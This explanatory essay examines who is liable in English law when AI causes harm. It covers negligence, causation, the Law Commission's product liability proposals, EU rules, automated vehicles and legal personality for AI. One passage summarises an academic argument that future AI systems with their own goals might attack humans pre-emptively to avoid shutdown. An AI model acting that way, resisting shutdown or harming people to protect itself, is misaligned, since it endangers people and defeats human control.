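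The taskforce is tougher on developers when the AI itself does something unexpected. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the taskforce considers developers, or the organisations that deploy the AI, "highly likely" to be liable for its autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The taskforce compares an autonomous system with a child, whose limited independence does not usually break the chain of causation. This weakens the argument that a robot's strange behaviour frees its makers from liability. But the taskforce also accepts that courts may struggle to hold providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless tort law develops further. Negligence also still requires a breach, so a parent who supervised a child sensibly is not liable just because the child hurt someone.

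The final version also added a way for patients to sue a hospital that was not itself careless. Some organisations have a "non-delegable" duty, which means they can hand over the work but not the legal responsibility for it. In the UKJT's example, an NHS trust buys a diagnostic tool with a defect that harms a patient. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, though it can seek a contribution from the developer afterwards. This would help the patient in the Commission's hospital example, who might otherwise have to work out which of several firms was at fault. It may not help if every firm was careful. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, describe the doctrine as liability for harm that results from a contractor's negligence.

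### When not using AI is negligent

Professionals must meet the standard of a reasonably competent member of their profession, and the UKJT applies that standard to their choice of tools. It concludes that a radiologist could be negligent for not using a highly effective and affordable AI system that would have found a tumour. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) gives two more of the UKJT's examples: an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud in a huge set of similar transactions, and a solicitor who does not advise a client to consider an AI tool for reviewing large numbers of documents.

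This follows from ordinary principles, under which a doctor who ignored X-rays after other doctors had adopted them would also have been negligent. The difficulty is showing that a particular tool has become part of competent practice, and the mixed results from X-rays and breast screening do not settle that. The standard of care can rise as the evidence improves, without any action by Parliament.

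### Filling the gaps in causation

The UKJT sees no general difficulty in applying the but-for test to AI. In many disputes, the system's autonomy has nothing to do with what caused the loss. Where the system's opacity hides the cause, the taskforce's draft, as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, said it expected problems "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those elsewhere in the law.

Missing records are one such problem. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had failed to measure the noise on its ships, which made it hard to prove that noise had damaged a seaman's hearing. The Court of Appeal held that judges should view a claimant's evidence generously when the defendant's breach has made proof difficult. The UKJT suggests doing the same if a developer should have recorded a system's inputs but did not. The principle does not help a claimant if the developer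 kept every record it should have and still cannot explain the output.

Experiments may help there, because experts could run the system again with different inputs or safeguards to see whether the harm would probably have happened anyway. It may be easier to prove what an AI system would have done than what a doctor would have done, since no court can make a doctor repeat a diagnosis a thousand times under slightly different conditions. But the experiment is reliable only if someone has kept the version of the system that caused the harm. An adaptive system may have changed since the accident, which is one reason to think that the UKJT's definition leaves out something important.

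If experiments fail, the UKJT suggests that a court might extend the *Fairchild* exception to AI. The victim would then need to show only that the defendant's breach had materially increased the risk. Courts have not applied the exception outside personal injury, though some lawyers argue they should. Even applying it to the injured infant's case would be a considerable extension, because the workers in *Fairchild* knew that a breach had caused their illness, but not whose, while the infant's family may not know whether a breach played any part.

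The final statement also covers material contribution, which applies when several wrongdoers contributed to the same harm. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe its example of two waste plants, one run by AI, that carelessly discharge equal amounts into a river and together push pollution over a threshold. If neither discharge was enough alone, each is in fact a but-for cause of the harm. The principle matters more with three plants, any two of which would have exceeded the threshold, because each operator can then argue that its own waste made no difference. Green's method would make all three liable. The similarity between her method and the statement does not show that she influenced it.

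### How well the view holds up

Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the causation gap was more theoretical than real. He argued that in practice somebody has decided to use AI for a purpose, and that the harm is usually caused by this decision or sometimes by a decision not to use it. He also pointed out that the courts had found a way to deal with causation in the mesothelioma cases.

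His first argument is a good answer to the view that AI acts without any human involvement, but it does not help a claimant much if the decision to use the AI was sensible and the mistake lay inside the system. The mesothelioma cases are also mixed evidence that the common law can adapt on its own. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, so victims could lose part of their compensation if some employers had gone out of business. Parliament reversed that result for mesothelioma within three months.

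Others were less satisfied with existing law. While the statement was still a draft, the Law Society's chief executive, Ian Jeffery, said it needed to be easier to prove what caused AI harm and who should pay, according to CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026). The taskforce also has an interest in an optimistic answer, since part of its job is to promote the use of English law. Its chair, Sir Geoffrey Vos, argued in his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* (2026) that commercial parties will choose legal systems that are clear about liability for AI. This interest is no reason to reject the taskforce's analysis, but few court cases have tested it.

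Lavy acknowledged to the Law Gazette that AI may cause harm even when the decision to deploy it was reasonable and nobody was negligent. He also said that the drafters had deliberately avoided expressing an opinion on what the law should be. Yet Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* quotes him as saying that remedies for AI harms do not require a new liability regime. These remarks are compatible only if he meant that existing law can determine who, if anyone, is liable. The drafters accept that sometimes nobody will be, writing that without fault "the risk of harm lies where it falls" (quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026), which means that the victim bears the loss.

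## The case for new law, including legal personality for AI

Supporters of new law object to leaving victims to bear the loss. A court cannot make a careful firm pay in negligence, but Parliament can make whoever sells a product pay for the injuries it causes. It did so for physical products in 1987, and the Law Commission has provisionally proposed extending that regime to AI. A far more radical idea is to make the AI system a legal person that victims could sue.

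### Why the 1987 Act probably misses software

Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a product is defective if it is less safe than people generally have a right to expect. The Act defines a product as any goods or electricity, including components, and English judges have usually thought of goods as things one can touch. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a Court of Appeal judge remarked that a disk carrying a computer program counted as goods but the program itself did not. The Law Commission also doubts that software alone counts as goods, and in 2025 it thought it unlikely that the producer of a purely software AI system could be liable under the Act.

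Suppose a patient with diabetes buys an insulin pump whose built-in AI calculates a dangerous dose. The pump is a product, so she can claim against its producer. If she downloads an app that makes the same mistake and follows its advice, she probably cannot, because the app probably does not count as a product, although electricity does.

According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the Commission's review of product liability began on 31 July 2025. Green had already left by then. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) include the question of whether to widen the definition of "product" to cover intangible software. The argument for widening it does not depend on AI being exceptional, since a bug in an ordinary app exposes the same gap.

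### The proposals of October 2026

The Law Commission's public consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027. According to the Commission's *Product liability* project page, the new definition of a product would include software and AI systems, however the supplier delivers them. It would also include design features of social media and other online platforms.

Today a victim can sue the producer, the importer and in some cases the supplier, which is little help if an overseas firm sold the product directly to a consumer. The Commission would extend liability to online marketplaces, fulfilment service providers (firms that store and ship goods for other sellers) and the UK representatives of foreign manufacturers. It would also clarify who is liable when someone substantially modifies a product after supply, for example if a hospital retrains a diagnostic system. Because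 the Act already covers components, the developer of a foundation model inside a defective product might be liable too. But developers would surely use the defence that component makers have when the fault lies wholly in the design of the finished product.

Victims could also claim for more kinds of harm. According to the directory Legal 500, the Act currently covers death, personal injury and damage to private property worth more than £275, but not damage to business property or to the defective product itself. The Commission would add lost or corrupted data and damage to property that people use for both work and private life, and would create a new framework for psychiatric harm. It would not add purely financial losses, so the changes would not help the investors who lost money because of an AI system's false statements.

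### Help with proving a defect

The victim must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, which can be hard even for physical products. In *Gee v DePuy* (2018), more than 300 people with metal hip implants failed to prove that the implants were defective.

The Commission proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect, under which the court treats a product as defective once the claimant proves certain basic facts, unless the defendant proves otherwise. If the insulin app recommended ten times the normal dose, for example, the developer might have to show that the patient had typed in the wrong weight. If nobody could find out what went wrong, the developer would lose on that point, whereas under the ordinary rule the patient would.

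The effect of a presumption depends on which basic facts trigger it. Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, a court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose court-ordered evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect is likely, and the same applies to causation.

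English courts can already draw some inferences of this kind. In *Ide v ATB Sales* (2008), the Court of Appeal upheld a finding that a broken bicycle handlebar was defective, although nobody had established exactly why it broke. A presumption would probably matter more for AI, because a wrong diagnosis looks like a right one until the patient gets worse.

The Commission would add a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases with exceptional difficulties of proof. The name suggests dividing the loss between the parties, as the House of Lords did in the mesothelioma case *Barker v Corus*. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a defect caused an injury worth £100,000 in damages. Under the ordinary rule the claimant gets nothing, because she must show that the defect more likely than not caused the injury. If damages were proportional to the probability, she would get £40,000. But at 60% she would get £60,000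 instead of £100,000, so such a mechanism could hurt victims with good evidence unless courts kept it for the exceptional cases.

Lawyers disagree about how far the law should help claimants. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) argued in a separate consultation on product safety that courts should presume a defect at least when the manufacturer has recalled the product. It strongly opposed any presumption that a product is safe. The law firm Freshfields warned the Commission that overly dramatic reforms in claimants' favour would burden businesses and make the UK less attractive to investors, according to its *New terms of reference for UK product liability reform project*. Each group's clients stand to gain from its position.

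### What counts as a defect in AI

A wider definition of "product" does not settle when an AI product is defective. Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) carries the abstract of an article by Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University. She argues that the usual test for defects is hard to apply to AI because AI exhibits "behavior", while traditional products have static conditions. The law can hold people and companies to standards of behaviour, but not products.

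It is harder to say whether a diagnostic system is defective than whether a kettle with a cracked element is, because the system can work as its designers intended and still miss a tumour. Such a system might miss five tumours in every hundred where radiologists miss ten. If every miss is a defect, the producer must pay for the remaining errors despite having halved their number, and may withdraw the system. If only the overall record counts, no miss is a defect and five patients go without compensation. The Law Commission promises a clearer and more structured framework for deciding what a defect is. The value of its other proposals to victims of AI depends heavily on which comparison judges must make under that framework.

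The Commission would also keep the existing defences, with updates for digital products. One protects a producer if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The makers of the thoroughly tested robot that injured an infant would certainly raise this defence. They might fail, because in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001) the High Court refused it to producers of blood infected with hepatitis C. The producers argued that they could not have detected the virus in a particular bag, but they knew that some bags carried it. AI developers likewise know that their systems sometimes do harmful things that testing did not reveal. Another defence applies if the defect did not exist when the producer supplied the product, which could become a serious obstacle for people harmed by systems that keep learning after supply.

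The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027. In January 2026, Baker McKenzie still expected it in late 2026 or early 2027. Parliament would have to legislate after the report, so people harmed by AI in the next year or two will probably have to rely on current law.

### Cars and the European comparison

Parliament has gone further for automated vehicles, passing the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 after a joint report by the Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart. Green was a Commissioner at the time, but her colleague Nicholas Paines, the Commissioner for public law, was responsible for the project.

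When an authorised vehicle is driving itself, prosecutors cannot charge the person in the driving seat with offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. That person must still insure the car and take over when the car gives proper warning. The company behind the self-driving system is responsible to a regulator for how the car drives, and commits an offence if it hides safety information. Under an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. The victim has to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but does not have to show why it did so.

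This solves the problem of opacity for the victim, but it is hard to copy for other kinds of AI. Every car on the road must already have insurance, and driving is a single task that a regulator can define and test, whereas a general-purpose model may give medical advice to one user and write software for the next. The scheme has also taken a long time to introduce. The two Commissions began work in 2018, and in 2025 the government aimed to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

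The European Union has instead broadened its product liability law. Freshfields' *Changes on the horizon* notes that the revised directive covers standalone software and eases the burden of proof. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Northern Ireland must adopt the directive by the same date, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*, so someone in Belfast could soon have a stronger claim over a faulty app than someone in Birmingham.

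The directive does little for people who suffer purely financial loss or discrimination. The EU withdrew a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims who had to prove fault, partly by letting courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal amid renewed calls for legislation.

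### Where the UK government stands

The UK has no general AI statute. It relies on existing laws and regulators and, for the most capable models, on developers' voluntary cooperation with the government's AI Security Institute. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) complained that developers were too free to pass liability on to organisations that use their systems and are often less able to spot the risks. It made 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for developers, and Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (2026) reported that the government had two months to respond. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed inadequate liability and redress among ten critical gaps and backed a statutory duty on developers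 to prevent harm. The Law Commission's current, fourteenth programme of work includes product liability and automated decision-making by public bodies.

### Making the AI system liable

Under all these schemes, a human or a company would pay. The Law Commission ended its 2025 paper with the alternative of granting some AI systems legal personality. This discussion takes up little more than two of the paper's thirty pages, but press coverage dwelt on it. Lawyers were more interested in other parts. Freshfields picked out the liability gaps and the doubt about software, while HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability for AI* mentioned legal personality only to note that the UKJT's draft did not refer to it.

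A legal person need not have a mind. In *Bumper Development* (1991), the Court of Appeal allowed a ruined Hindu temple, which was a legal person in India, to claim a stolen bronze statue in the English courts, with a human acting on its behalf. In 2017 the European Parliament raised the possibility of a new legal category for robots but took no further steps. Experts in AI and other fields responded to the idea with an open letter calling legal personality for robots ethically and legally inappropriate. The letter had 285 signatories by the time of the Commission's paper.

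The Commission gives three reasons for granting AI systems legal personality. Victims could sue the system itself, which would fill liability gaps. Developers might innovate more if its liabilities were separate from their own. A system that could be liable would also have an incentive to behave safely. But developers could use the system as a "liability shield", and letting it hold the money and other assets it needs to pay a claim would be complicated.

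Legal personality alone would not fill the gap in negligence. The court would still need a standard of care for the system, and the Commission asks whether a reasonable human professional is the right comparison for a system that may be much better at some tasks and worse at others. If the system met the standard, the victim's negligence claim would still fail.

Lawrence Solum, an American legal theorist, answered the objection about assets in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992). He imagined an AI system managing property as a trustee, and suggested it could carry insurance to pay for its mistakes. Insurance would work, but it weakens the case for personality. If the law can require an AI system to carry insurance, it can require the developer or owner to carry it instead, as it does with cars.

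The argument from incentives is harder to replace. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein consider future AI systems with goals of their own. If humans can switch off such a system or take whatever it has, it has little to lose by attacking them first, and humans have a similar reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights to make contracts, own property and sue would let both sides gain from repeated small exchanges, giving each a reason to keep the peace. The argument assumes that the system values what a court could take away. A fine would not deter a system that does not care about money, and it is unclear how a court could find out whether it does.

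Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the most persuasive case against legal personality for AI in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017). They argued that people could use artificial legal persons to escape their own obligations, and that nobody could hold such persons properly to account. One of their examples is the International Tin Council, an organisation of states that traded tin to support its price and ran out of money in 1985. Its creditors sued the member states, but the House of Lords held that the debts belonged to the Council alone. An AI system with legal personality and little money could leave an injured person in the same position. Developers can already put a risky product into a company with few assets, but that is not a good reason to give them another way to avoid liability.

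### Thresholds and the comparison with companies

Proposals for legal personality do not extend to simple systems such as spam filters, so the law would need a test for which systems qualify. The Law Commission notes that theorists have proposed autonomy, awareness and intentionality as criteria, and that it would be difficult to decide where to draw the line. These criteria are also poorly suited to closing liability gaps. The gaps depend on whether humans can predict and control a system, so a system with no awareness can create one. The law made companies persons because it was useful, even though they have no awareness of their own.

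The Commission asks whether AI systems should have owners, as companies have shareholders, and whether those owners should have limited liability. Shareholders can lose what they invested but do not have to pay the company's debts. In return, a company must register, name its directors and the people with significant control over it, and file annual accounts. An AI system would probably need similar requirements, along with a way for courts to punish it if it committed a crime. Identifying the system could also be difficult, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model and retrain them all a month later.

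In July 2025, the Commission concluded it was not clear that any existing AI system was advanced enough to warrant legal personality. It expected the option to receive more attention as AI improved. Systems have since become more capable, which makes the question more pressing but does not resolve the objections about assets and accountability.

### What Green's team did about DAOs

In its work on decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), Green's team had already considered whether a new technology needed its own kind of legal person. A DAO is a group of people who run a joint project partly through software on a blockchain (a shared digital record), often by voting with digital tokens. Many DAOs have never registered as a company or anything else. The Law Commission published a scoping paper on them in July 2024, two months before Green left.

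The Commission found that an unregistered DAO might be an unincorporated association, or a general partnership if its members were in business together for profit. Partners are personally liable for the debts of the business, so someone who had only bought a few tokens could be unexpectedly liable if the law treated them as a partner. In *Sarcuni v bZx DAO* (2023), a federal court in California allowed customers who had lost cryptocurrency in a hack to pursue claims against token holders as partners.

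Even so, the Commission did not recommend a special legal entity for DAOs, because DAOs varied too much and there was no consensus about what such an entity should look like. It suggested that the government review more general questions, such as whether company law allows enough use of technology in running an organisation, and whether a new form of non-profit association with limited liability would be useful.

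The work on DAOs is evidence of how Green's team approached uncertain legal status, not of what she thinks about AI. The team worked out how existing law would classify DAOs and who would be liable, and preferred adjusting general rules to creating a new kind of legal person for one technology. The same approach to AI would favour the product liability review over legal personality. But DAO members wanted protection from debts that the law might already make them pay, whereas the family of the injured infant needs someone to be liable to compensate them.
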